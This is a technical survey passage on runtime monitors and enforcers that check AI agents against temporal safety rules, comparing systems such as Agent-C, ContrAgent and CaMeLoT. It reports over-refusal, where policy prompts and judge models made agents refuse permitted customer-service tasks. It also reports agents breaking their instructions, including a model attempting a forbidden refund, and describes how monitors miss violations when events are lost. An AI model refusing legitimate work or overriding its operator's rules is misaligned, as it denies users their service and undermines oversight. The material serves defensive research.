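These verdicts depend on the monitor receiving every event in the right order. It could miss a manager's approval of an export by phone or the agent's refusal in an earlier session, and the network could deliver an approval late. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four basic changes to a trace. Loss removes one position, reordering swaps two neighbouring positions, corruption replaces the propositions at one position, and stutter repeats a position. A labelling error is a kind of corruption. The table shows how loss, reordering and stutter affect the running rule.

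| What happened | What the monitor received | Change | Correct verdict | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform} | {refuse}, {perform} | loss | undecided | **violated** |
| {refuse}, {perform} | {perform} | loss | violated | **undecided** |
| {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform} | {authorize}, {refuse}, {perform} | reordering | undecided | **violated** |
| {authorize}, {refuse}, {perform} | {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform} | reordering | violated | **undecided** |
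| {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform} | {refuse}, {authorize}, {perform}, {perform} | stutter | undecided | undecided |

The first row could describe the approval by phone. The second describes a case where the agent refuses on Monday, and the monitor starts with an empty memory when the user returns on Tuesday. Each session complies with the rule when checked separately. To catch the breach, the monitor has to keep its bit of memory from Monday.

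Stutter, the repetition of a position, doesn't affect whether the running rule holds, because the rule has no "next" or "previous" operator. But in the variant where an approval covers only one export, if the software logs a single export twice, the monitor reports a breach that never happened.

In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given kind of change. They show that a verdict that is trustworthy after one such change is trustworthy after any number of them. To check whether a verdict is trustworthy when events are lost, a developer therefore needs to consider only the loss of a single event.

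For the running rule, the kind of error the monitor can make depends on which events can go missing. If only approvals can, the monitor may raise false alarms but can't miss a violation, because adding an approval to a compliant trace never creates one. If approvals always arrive but refusals and exports may not, every violation the monitor reports is real, but it may miss others. A company that wants to act on alarms without investigating each one should therefore take particular care that approvals reach the monitor.

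A missing event may also affect the monitor only temporarily. If the monitor can no longer determine whether a refusal is in force, it can do so again once it receives the next refusal or approval. But when a refusal is absolute, meaning no approval can lift it, a monitor that missed the only refusal would stay wrong for the rest of the session.

### Verdicts from a partial trace

A monitor can account for the possibility that its trace is incomplete. Bollig treats a verdict as a statement about what an observer can know, so the monitor may report "violated" only if the rule is broken in every conversation compatible with the observed events. The monitor can then infer some unseen events from their effects. For example, if the export tool works only when an approval is on file, a successful export shows that somebody approved it.

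This stricter standard can make a monitorable rule unmonitorable. Suppose approvals can occur at any time but the monitor never receives them. Any export after a refusal might have been approved in between, so a verdict of "violated" is never justified and the monitor must return "undecided" forever. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor for the AgentDojo recordings in effect assumed that nobody had given an approval. An operator can adopt that assumption deliberately by defining *authorize* as a recorded approval. An approval by phone then doesn't count until someone records it.

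The monitor's record often shows roughly where information is missing. Kallwies and colleagues represent an uncertain turn as the set of things that may have happened in it, and their monitor tracks every state it could be in. Suppose the agent refuses the export in turn 1, an employee phones the manager about it in turn 3, and the agent exports the records in turn 5. The monitor has a record of the call but not of its outcome, so turn 3 is either {authorize} or { }.

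The monitor can narrow down the possibilities if it has reliable background knowledge. Suppose that every approval leads to a confirmation message in the next turn:

always(authorize → next confirm)

| Turn | What the monitor receives | Does the refusal stand? | With the assumption about confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refusal | yes | yes |
| 2 | nothing relevant | yes | yes |
| 3 | call with unknown outcome | yes or no | yes or no |
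| 4 | no confirmation | yes or no | yes |
| 5 | export | possible breach | certain breach |

The missing confirmation in turn 4 rules out an approval in turn 3. If a confirmation had arrived, the monitor's verdict would still be inconclusive, because the assumption allows confirmations with other causes. Kallwies and colleagues point out that the developer must give the monitor the assumption separately from the rule. If the developer instead wrote "assumption → rule" as one formula, the monitor would have to cover cases where the assumption is false, so it couldn't use the missing confirmation to rule anything out.

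The same method can handle earlier sessions whose records are missing. The monitor would start by allowing for both cases, with and without a refusal still in effect. Every export would then count as a possible breach until a refusal or approval arrived. In a company where most exports are routine and nobody has refused them, this would produce many warnings.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that language models could help fill gaps in a trace by proposing what probably happened. If the proposals prove unreliable, the monitor would discard them and return to the ordinary semantics. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea. For the export rule, a guess that the manager probably agreed could justify asking the manager, but it would be a poor reason to lift the refusal.

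Monitors can do more when there is a good model of how events get lost. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) develops a way to build monitors that are provably complete and optimal for a given model of the loss. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. A company may know how often its network drops messages, but it is unlikely to know how often managers give spoken approvals that are never logged.

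Reordering is easier to handle when it can be detected. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin et al., 2019) gives algorithms that reason soundly and completely about delayed, reordered or lost messages, using a three-valued semantics to account for partial knowledge. Such methods reconstruct the verdict that a correctly ordered trace would give (*Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, 2026).

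Another approach is to make the verdict independent of the order of events that don't affect each other. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a three-valued semantics with this property, but monitor size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. This approach also wouldn't help with the reordered traces in the table, because a refusal and an approval of the same request affect each other, and whether the export is allowed depends on their order.

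Numbering the events is a remedy with less overhead. If the monitor has received a refusal as event 1 and an export as event 3, the gap shows that event 2 is missing, and the monitor can report "undecided" until it arrives. The export was allowed if event 2 is an approval, and a breach if it is an unrelated message. A monitor that only reports can wait for event 2, but an enforcer has to decide whether to let the export through.

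## Building the monitor and limiting its size

The one-bit monitor for the export rule comes from the definition of "since". The formula "¬authorize since refuse" is true in a turn if the agent refuses in that turn, or if the formula was true in the previous turn and nobody authorizes the request in this one. If blocked(t) is its value in turn t, then

blocked(t) = refuse(t) ∨ (blocked(t−1) ∧ ¬authorize(t))

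The starting value, blocked(0), is false because no refusal is in effect before the conversation begins. The monitor reports a violation in any turn where perform(t) and blocked(t) are both true.

The values of blocked match the *standing* column in the earlier table. When the agent exports the records in turn 4 of the violating conversation, blocked(4) = false ∨ (true ∧ true) = true, so the monitor reports a violation. In the compliant conversation, the approval makes blocked(4) = false ∨ (true ∧ false) = false, so the monitor accepts the exports in turns 5 and 6.

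The monitor must update the bit before it checks for an export. If it used the old value, it would miss an agent that refuses and exports in the same turn, and it would raise a false alarm if the approval and the export came in the same turn.

We can also describe the monitor as an automaton with three states. It starts in "clear".

| State | What happens in the turn | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | No refusal | Clear |
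| Clear | Refusal, no export | Blocked |
| Clear | Refusal and export | Violated |
| Blocked | Approval, no new refusal | Clear |
| Blocked | No approval or a new refusal, and no export | Blocked |
| Blocked | No approval or a new refusal, and an export | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Monitors for other agent rules are about as small. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail. Its hand-written safety rules for two agent benchmarks each need an automaton of two to four states. *Agentproof* (2026), which checks agent workflows before deployment, found that all 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation were of a kind that small automata can check.

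### One bit for each temporal operator

Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), extended this calculation to every formula with past operators. They were building a tool at NASA for testing Java programs. Their method splits a formula into its subformulas and, in each turn, computes their values from the smallest to the largest. A temporal subformula needs only current values and values from one turn earlier:

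| Subformula | True now if |
|---|---|
| previous A | A was true in the previous turn |
| once A | A is true now, or "once A" was true in the previous turn |
| historically A | A is true now, and "historically A" was true in the previous turn, if there was one |
| A since B | B is true now, or A is true now and "A since B" was true in the previous turn |

Without its outer "always", the past version of the export rule has seven subformulas. Storing the old and new values of all seven takes 14 bits, but the calculation uses only one of the old values, that of "¬authorize since refuse". In general, the monitor needs one bit per temporal operator. The variant in which an approval covers only one export has four such operators, so it needs at most four bits. Neither the number of bits nor the time needed to process a turn depends on the length of the conversation.

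Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* shows that no method can do better in general. Suppose there are *k* rules about unrelated matters, each with one past operator and its own triggering event. Any of the *k* events might come next, so the monitor must distinguish all 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, which takes *k* bits. Other languages can require much more memory. Roşu proved that for regular expressions with a negation operator, the memory required can grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the expression.

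Developers also have to decide what "previous" means in turn 1. Havelund and Roşu assume that nothing changed before monitoring began, so "previous A" has the same value as A. Roşu's later algorithm makes "previous A" false in turn 1, as we do here. The choice affects the rule "always(perform → previous once authorize)", which requires the approval to come in an earlier turn than the export. A conversation that opens with an approval and an export in the same turn breaks this rule under our definition but complies under Havelund and Roşu's 2002 definition.

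Havelund and Roşu point out that evaluating the propositions takes longer than evaluating the logic, so a monitor should skip any proposition that can't affect the result. This could save a lot of work for a conversational agent, because the labeller may have to call a language model to decide *refuse*. While a refusal stands, the monitor can look up *authorize* first. If there is no approval, the request stays blocked whether or not the agent refuses again, so the labeller can skip *refuse* in that turn.

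The update rules are simple enough that Cohen and Peled had GPT-4 write monitors from a description of the rules. Their full process, which started from English sentences, was about 94% accurate on 15 specifications. GPT-4 also tested the monitors and wrongly rejected four correct ones. An ordinary program can generate the monitor from the formula without such errors, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

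### Automata and progression for future operators

For formulas with future operators, a monitor can use formula progression, the turn-by-turn rewriting in Alamdari and colleagues' TRAC. Let W stand for "¬perform weak-until authorize" and φ for the future version of the export rule, "always(refuse → W)". On the violating conversation, progression gives:

| After turn | Propositions | What the remaining turns must satisfy |
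|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | | φ |
| 1 | refuse | φ ∧ W |
| 2 | none | φ ∧ W |
| 3 | none | φ ∧ W |
| 4 | perform | false |

In the compliant conversation, the approval in turn 4 satisfies W. This leaves φ, which the two exports don't change. Only three formulas can occur, and they correspond to the states "clear", "blocked" and "violated".

This works only if the program simplifies the formula as it goes. Progression adds another W every time the agent repeats its refusal, so without simplification ten refusals would leave ten copies. Other formulas grow faster, and *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single step can double a formula's length. With suitable simplification, however, only finitely many formulas can arise, so they eventually repeat.

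A developer can instead compute all these formulas in advance and make each one a state of a deterministic automaton. Processing a turn then takes a single lookup, but the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) logically different ways to combine *n* conditions using "and", "or" and "not". For four conditions this is 65,536, and for five it is more than four billion. The export rule and most other short rules need far fewer states.

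Past operators avoid the double exponential, but some rules are much longer when written with them. Roşu and Havelund's *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* gives an algorithm for future operators that is as simple as the one for past operators but reads the trace backwards, so it suits an auditor checking finished logs but not a live monitor.

Winkler and colleagues compared automata with progression on formulas built from real business records. For each set of records, a program found rules that the recorded processes followed and joined them into one long formula. The methods were tested on 3,637 pairs of a formula and a trace, with a limit of three minutes per pair. The automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. When both finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Its failures almost always occurred while it was building the automaton,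 before it had processed any of the trace. A combined method, which uses progression while it builds the automaton in the background, finished 3,577.

Joining rules into one formula takes more computation, but it lets a monitor detect conflicts between them. Suppose one rule requires the agent to send a report eventually, and another forbids it to send reports after the ticket closes. If the ticket closes before the agent has sent a report, the agent could still satisfy either rule, but not both. Two separate monitors would not detect this conflict. Winkler and colleagues' monitor detects it immediately by checking whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula. These checks took 62% of the running time of progression on average.

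### Many rules and many propositions

Suppose a company has twenty rules that need one bit each. If the monitor runs them side by side, it stores 20 bits and updates each one every turn. A developer could instead combine the twenty automata into one whose states each record the condition of every rule. That automaton can have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, not counting violations. It holds no more information than the 20 bits, but it lists every combination in advance, even though a 30-turn conversation can pass through at most 31 of them.

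The product is smaller when the rules are related. If the twenty bits record steps that always happen in a fixed order, only 21 combinations can occur. *PrefixGuard* multiplies a rule's automaton by a model of the agent's behaviour built from earlier runs, keeps only the reachable combinations, and uses them to calculate how likely a run is to break the rule.

Related rules can also share bits. If five rules refer to a standing refusal, the monitor needs to compute it only once. In *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, Demir and Ulus (2026) merge all identical subformulas in a set of rules and keep a separate verdict for each rule. Their program checked 30 rules on a trace of a million steps in 0.80 seconds, compared with 4.42 seconds when it ran the rules one after another. Part of the speedup came from reading the trace once instead of 30 times. At these speeds, checking the temporal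 logic takes almost no time compared with running a language model as the labeller.

Having many propositions causes a different problem, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. With 15 propositions, as in SpecGuard by Li and colleagues, the input at each turn can be any of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of labels. If the export rule's three propositions were among 15, a table with an entry for every state and input would need 98,304 entries. The automaton's table above handles the same cases in seven rows. Each row gives a condition, called a symbolic guard, that matches many inputs. For example, the row for a refusal and an export in the "clear" state matches 8,192 inputs, because the other 13 propositions can have any value.

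### Rules about particular requests, users and files

A monitor that keeps a separate bit for each request needs more memory as the number of requests grows. If the rule also distinguishes users, the monitor needs a bit for each pair of request and user, which comes to 500,000 bits for 1,000 requests and 500 users. It can save space by storing only the requests or pairs that have a standing refusal.

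MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, works with tables of this kind. It searches for violations, so the developer gives it the negation of the rule:

perform(x) ∧ (¬authorize(x) since refuse(x))

Here is an example with two requests, numbered 4417 and 5230.

| Turn | Event | Requests with a standing refusal | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse(4417) | 4417 | none |
| 2 | refuse(5230) | 4417, 5230 | none |
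| 3 | authorize(4417) | 5230 | none |
| 4 | perform(4417) | 5230 | none |
| 5 | perform(5230) | 5230 | 5230 |

In each turn, the monitor updates its table by removing requests that someone has authorized and adding those the agent has refused, then looks for requests in the table that are also among the current exports. This last step is a join, the operation databases use to match rows from two tables.

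MonPoly's tables have to be finite, which restricts the formulas it accepts. "¬refuse(x)" alone has no finite table, because there are infinitely many requests the agent hasn't refused. "Perform(x) ∧ ¬refuse(x)" has a finite table, because the monitor can start with the table for "Perform(x)" and remove the refused requests. Kekatos and colleagues use MonPoly for agent rules because their rules fit this restricted language, known as the safe-range fragment. They also mention VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

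DejaVu, another first-order monitor for past operators, stores sets as binary decision diagrams. It gives each new value, such as a request number, a binary code, and a diagram tests the bits of that code one by one to determine whether the value belongs to the set. Codes of 20 bits are enough for about a million values. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers turns a set into its complement, so DejaVu can also represent all the requests the agent hasn't refused, including those nobody has made yet. It applies the same update rules as Havelund and Roşu's algorithm, but stores a set where that algorithm stores a bit.

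*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that neither tool checks whether a violation has become inevitable. The export rule does not need this check, because the agent can always avoid a violation by not exporting the records.

For some rules, no fixed amount of memory is enough. If no approval number may ever be used twice, the monitor has to store every number already used. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives a rule of this form as an example and notes that the problem exists even when every message arrives in order. The export rule has a milder version of this problem, because a refusal that nobody lifts stays in the table for the rest of the session.

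A time limit lets the monitor delete old entries. If refusals lapse after 24 hours, the monitor stores the time of the latest refusal for each request and deletes the entry a day later. With at most 200 refusals an hour, it never holds more than 4,800 entries, however long the session lasts. A limit on total refunds in any 24-hour period takes more memory, because the monitor must store each refund separately so that it can subtract it from the total 24 hours later. In both cases, memory is bounded only if there is a limit on how many events can occur in the period.

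For rules without data, Demir and Ulus calculate the bound exactly. An operator that looks back at most *b* steps needs to store no more than about *b*/2 separate intervals, so their program can reserve all its memory before the trace begins. Monitoring can still be slow when rules combine time limits with data. *Reelay* (2026) compares the Reelay monitor with DejaVu's timed version on two benchmarks. Reelay finished both within the time allowed and DejaVu finished neither, although Reelay also slowed down as the time limits in the rules grew.

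Some systems for agents avoid these data structures by storing the whole trace. *Soteria* (2026) adds each proposed tool call to the list of earlier calls and checks the extended list against all the safety rules before the call runs. After the call, it adds the result and checks any rules that depend on it. VIGIL, by Li and colleagues, writes out what a rule means for each position in the recorded trace, then passes the resulting formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

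Rereading the trace from the start for each of 1,000 calls means examining 500,500 positions instead of 1,000. That is acceptable when an agent makes one call every few seconds. A stored trace also lets a company add a rule mid-session and apply it to earlier turns, whereas a one-bit monitor installed after the agent's refusal would miss that refusal.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor examines a single trace, so it can't prove that an agent will always follow a rule. Havelund and Roşu accepted this limit in exchange for a method that works on large programs. The alternative, model checking, explores every possible behaviour of a system. This isn't practical for a language model, but it can be for a plan the model has written.

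CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, runs no tools until the whole plan has passed a check against the rules. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence in which one model writes a plan from the user's request and a separate model without tools reads untrusted material. CaMeL checks each tool call as the plan runs. CaMeLoT first converts the plan into an automaton, with a state for each point in the program and bits that record which tools the plan has already called. A model checker, nuXmv, then tests the rules on every path through the automaton. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model and prompts it to repair the plan.

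Suppose a plan requests approval only for large exports but exports the records either way. If the export is large, a monitor finds nothing wrong, but the model checker still finds the path without approval. CaMeLoT can also check liveness rules, such as requiring every ticket the agent opens to be resolved or escalated. It has the complete plan, so it doesn't need to wait for the conversation to end.

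CaMeLoT's rules use computation tree logic, which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the temporal operators, so they can require that an action remain available. For example, after the agent checks a bank account for suspicious transactions, it must still be able to change the password. An LTL formula can't express this because it describes one trace at a time.

In one test, a user told the agent that a colleague suspected a computer had been compromised, and asked it to skip the approval and disconnect the computer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a plan that left out required steps, and CaMeLoT rejected it. The researchers also wrote seven plans that each broke a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose most of these rules because CaMeL's checks can't express them, so the result is little evidence of how often such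 violations occur in practice.

They also tried to reproduce CaMeL's policies, and could fully check 22 of 28 before the plan ran. Most of the others depend on information available only later, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. Of the other 75, both systems allowed 42 and blocked 17. Those 17 blocks prevented work the user had legitimately requested, although the researchers had switched off plan repair for this comparison.

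CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans because its automaton leaves out the conditions in "if" statements and loops. Suppose a plan requests approval if the customer is high-risk, and later exports the records only if the customer is high-risk. The export always follows a request for approval, but the automaton treats the two tests as independent, so it contains a path that skips the request and still reaches the export.

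A more important limit for the export rule is that a plan can include a request for approval but not the manager's answer. CaMeLoT's approval rule requires only that the plan call *request_ir_approval* before a drastic action, so a plan that ignores the answer would pass. To find out whether the manager agreed, the company still needs a monitor that receives the approval while the plan runs.

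## Stopping a violation before it happens

A monitor that receives the manager's answer can report an unapproved export, but another customer's records may already have left the company. An enforcer checks the export request before the tool runs and can withhold it. The rules it can enforce depend on what it can do and which events it controls.

### What an enforcer can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that an enforcer that can only halt the system can uphold only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some trace violates it without having a bad prefix, which means the system could still comply after any finite part of that trace. An enforcer that halts at one of these points may stop a run that would have complied, and one that never halts allows the violation. An example of such a rule is that every request for a human is eventually met.

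Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the enforcer more powers in *Edit Automata* (2005). An edit automaton can halt the system, suppress an action or insert one of its own. The resulting trace must always satisfy the rule, and the automaton must not meaningfully change a run that already complies. Such an enforcer can uphold some rules that are not safety properties. An example is the rule that the agent eventually logs every export:

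always(perform → eventually log)

The enforcer can hold back the export request until the agent also sends a request to write the log entry, then carry out both in order. If the conversation ends first, the export never happens. The drawback is that the agent has to compose the entry before the export's result is available.

An enforcer that inserts actions needs limits that aren't in the formula. If it could insert *authorize*, it could make every export comply with the running rule, and the rule would no longer protect anything.

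*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes events that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. An enforcer that can block actions but not insert them can uphold a rule only if the rule is a safety property and cannot be broken by an event the enforcer can only observe. For a support agent, the events divide roughly as follows.

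| Event | Can the enforcer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| User's message | No |
| Approval or revocation by a manager | No |
| Passing of time | No |
| Agent's reply | Yes, until the user receives it |
| Agent's tool call | Yes, until the tool runs |
| Tool's result | It can keep the result from the agent but can't undo what the tool did |

The running rule meets both conditions. Only an export can move its automaton into the "violated" state, and the enforcer can block an export. No user message can break the rule, however often the user repeats the request or claims to have approval. The enforcer therefore needs only the monitor's one bit and the ability to withhold the call.

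The rule that a human must review each flagged message within 30 minutes is also a safety property, but an enforcer can't uphold it by blocking. The violation happens when the time runs out, and the enforcer can't keep time from passing or make someone do the review. The company could instead enforce a related rule, such as one that forbids the agent to continue the conversation if 30 minutes pass without a review.

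Xiao and colleagues build this distinction into the rules of their system, ContrAgent. Each rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption covers what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid information from the service that stores refund limits. The guarantee covers what the agent must do if the assumption holds, such as keeping refunds within those limits. When either part fails, ContrAgent reports which one, so an operator can tell a faulty service from a misbehaving agent.

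### Where to intervene

An enforcer can hold a finished reply, check a tool call before it runs, or intervene while the model is still generating its output.

Holding the reply, as SpecGuard does with its private buffer, gives the labeller the complete text. But the user has to wait until the check finishes, and the company can't display the reply word by word as the model writes it. The export rule needs this kind of check if the agent could disclose the records in its reply, such as by listing a customer's last three orders.

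A tool call is easier to check because it has a fixed format and has no effect outside the conversation until the software runs it. When checking calls, the enforcer can't treat a whole turn as one position. Suppose the agent calls the export tool and then, in the same turn, writes that it can't export the records. As one position, the turn is labelled {refuse, perform}, which breaches both versions of the rule. But no refusal was in force when the enforcer received the call, and the export has happened by the time it receives the refusal. Giving each call and each reply its own position avoids this problem, because the refusal then follows the export and applies only to later exports.

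The third option is to constrain generation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the surrounding software can discard tokens and have the model try again. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, does this. With an open model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C has the model generate the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and discards any argument of the wrong type.

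Agent-C checks the temporal rules once a call has all its arguments, rather than after each token, because a half-written call to *export_records* may not yet contain the customer number. The check is therefore the same as at the tool-call gate, but after a rejection Agent-C can delete the call and sample another one without running the whole prompt through the model again.

Commercial providers generally don't give access to all the token probabilities, so with their models, Agent-C checks each finished call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule.

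### How four systems check a call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The export rule could look like this:

```
rule @refused_export
trigger export_records
check refusal_stands
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to call *export_records*, AgentSpec evaluates *refusal_stands* and stops the agent if the result is true. AgentSpec's rule language has no temporal operators, so a developer must write code to compute *refusal_stands* from the conversation. Someone reading the rule alone can't tell whether an old approval would lift a new refusal.

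Most of the rules in AgentSpec's evaluation appear to concern the current action and state, such as whether a command deletes files or an object is fragile. The system prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household tasks and all violations in the driving scenarios tested. Its checks took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. These results show that checks before execution can work, but they provide little evidence about rules that depend on the order of events.

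Agent-C's language does express order. For example, the rule that an agent must open a file before reading it is

Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂)

"True" means that the rule applies to every call of *read*, and the last condition requires the two calls to name the same file. Other predicates require one call to follow another (*After*), require a sequence to occur (*Seq*), or restrict all or some calls of a tool (*Forall*, *Exists*). Rules can also use the output of an earlier call and look up facts in the company's database. For instance, the rule for order details requires that an earlier call identified the customer and that this customer owns the order.

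To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the history and translates the history and rules into first-order logic. The solver Z3 then searches for a complete trace that begins with this history and satisfies every rule. Agent-C allows the call if Z3 finds such a trace and discards it if Z3 finds none or gives no answer. This method can also reject a call that breaks no single rule but makes it impossible to satisfy all of them later.

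*Before* alone doesn't express the running rule. "An approval before every export" would require approval even for requests nobody has refused, and would accept an approval given before the refusal. Agent-C's trace also contains only tool calls, so it omits refusals written in prose. The company could add a tool for recording refusals, much as Kamath and colleagues did for user confirmations. The rule could then check whether a refusal still stands, though part of the rule's meaning would again be in other code.

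*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses first-order LTL on finite traces. It has the standard temporal operators and quantifiers over values in the trace, so a developer could write the future version of the export rule once for all requests. Before each tool call, AgentLTL adds the call to the history and checks the rules that can be broken before the run ends. It checks the others, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation", only at the end. Depending on a rule's severity, it logs a violation, sends the agent feedback or blocks the call.

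ContrAgent also uses LTL on finite traces, and it updates each rule by formula progression. According to its paper, the simplified formula may become false some time after the first bad prefix. With such a delay, an enforcer could let through the call that makes the violation inevitable. The export rule doesn't have this problem, because its formula becomes false at the export itself. In one test, ContrAgent took about 0.16 milliseconds per call.

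### After the enforcer blocks a call

An ordinary monitor for the export rule stays in the "violated" state once it gets there. If an enforcer did the same after blocking a call, it would treat the rest of the session as a violation even though the agent never exported anything. ContrAgent therefore removes a rejected call from the trace and returns the enforcer to the "blocked" state. The refusal still stands, and an approval in the next turn can lift it.

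The enforcer also has to respond to the agent. AgentSpec can stop the run, ask the user to confirm, have the model re-examine its plan, or carry out a prescribed action instead. For the export rule, the request for confirmation has to go to a manager rather than the user, who wants the export and isn't entitled to approve it. ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative, or pass it to a human. The agent receives the name of the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, the step it should take first, such as checking the refund policy.

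Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to rule-breaking calls on seven models. Each task required 2 to 50 calls to arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. "Block and warn" rejects a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Block and terminate", which they call soft-block, also lets the agent correct itself but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Compliance is the weighted share of rules satisfied, with a maximum of 1.

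| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Block and terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn helped five of the seven models. Termination lowered compliance for three, because many of these rules require the agent to do something, and a terminated run also fails on the steps it never reached. For the export rule, however, a terminated run complies fully. Block and warn is too weak for that rule because the enforcer has to keep blocking the export for as long as the refusal stands.

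Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the enforcer then blocks the deposit into another, the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Elkoussy and Perez warn about such half-finished procedures and think the right response depends on the case. A developer could put the check before the withdrawal, so that the enforcer allows or blocks the whole transfer.

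The same rules can help in training. Elkoussy and Perez used compliance with them as part of the reward when training a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full benchmark, its average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. An agent trained this way would attempt fewer forbidden calls, but only the enforcer can guarantee that a forbidden call doesn't run.

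### Effects on safety and completed tasks

Blocking every call would prevent all violations, so a test of an enforcer must also measure whether the agent still completes its tasks. Kamath and colleagues measured both on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline. In the table, "kept rules" is the share of conversations with no policy violation, and "useful" is the share with no violation in which the agent also completed the task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy.

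| Agent | Guard | Retail: kept rules | Retail: useful | Airline: kept rules | Airline: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
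| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C only runs calls that are consistent with the rules it has been given. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules than they did without a guard, which is a more informative result. This is partly because a completed task that broke a rule doesn't count as useful, so preventing the violation gives the agent another chance to do the task properly. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, although it let more violations through. The researchers wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and experts in that system might have written better ones.

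The Agent-C evaluation also includes 17 conversations written for each domain, in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 retail conversations. In one case, a user insisted on a refund to a payment method other than the original, and the model attempted it although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, none of the harmful requests succeeded.

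Discarding part of an output worked better than prompting the model again. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, 42.1% of conversations were useful with discarding and 36.5% with prompting again, and the model generated about 40% fewer tokens with discarding. Agent-C slows an agent down. An average task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on SOPBench, which gives an agent written procedures for seven kinds of customer service. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each area.

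| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse too much. This got worse as the procedures became longer. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two conditions but only 18% of those with ten or more. Newer models would probably follow a long prompt better. ContrAgent's results depended less on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. But the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68% instead of 90%, and an enforcer can do little about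 that.

The researchers replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that had ended in a forbidden action, and ContrAgent detected 75.1% of them. They then corrected every label for the most influential proposition, which was whether the main action had succeeded, but detection rose only to 75.4%. Most of the missed runs involved conditions that the rule library didn't cover, so even perfect labels wouldn't have let ContrAgent catch them.

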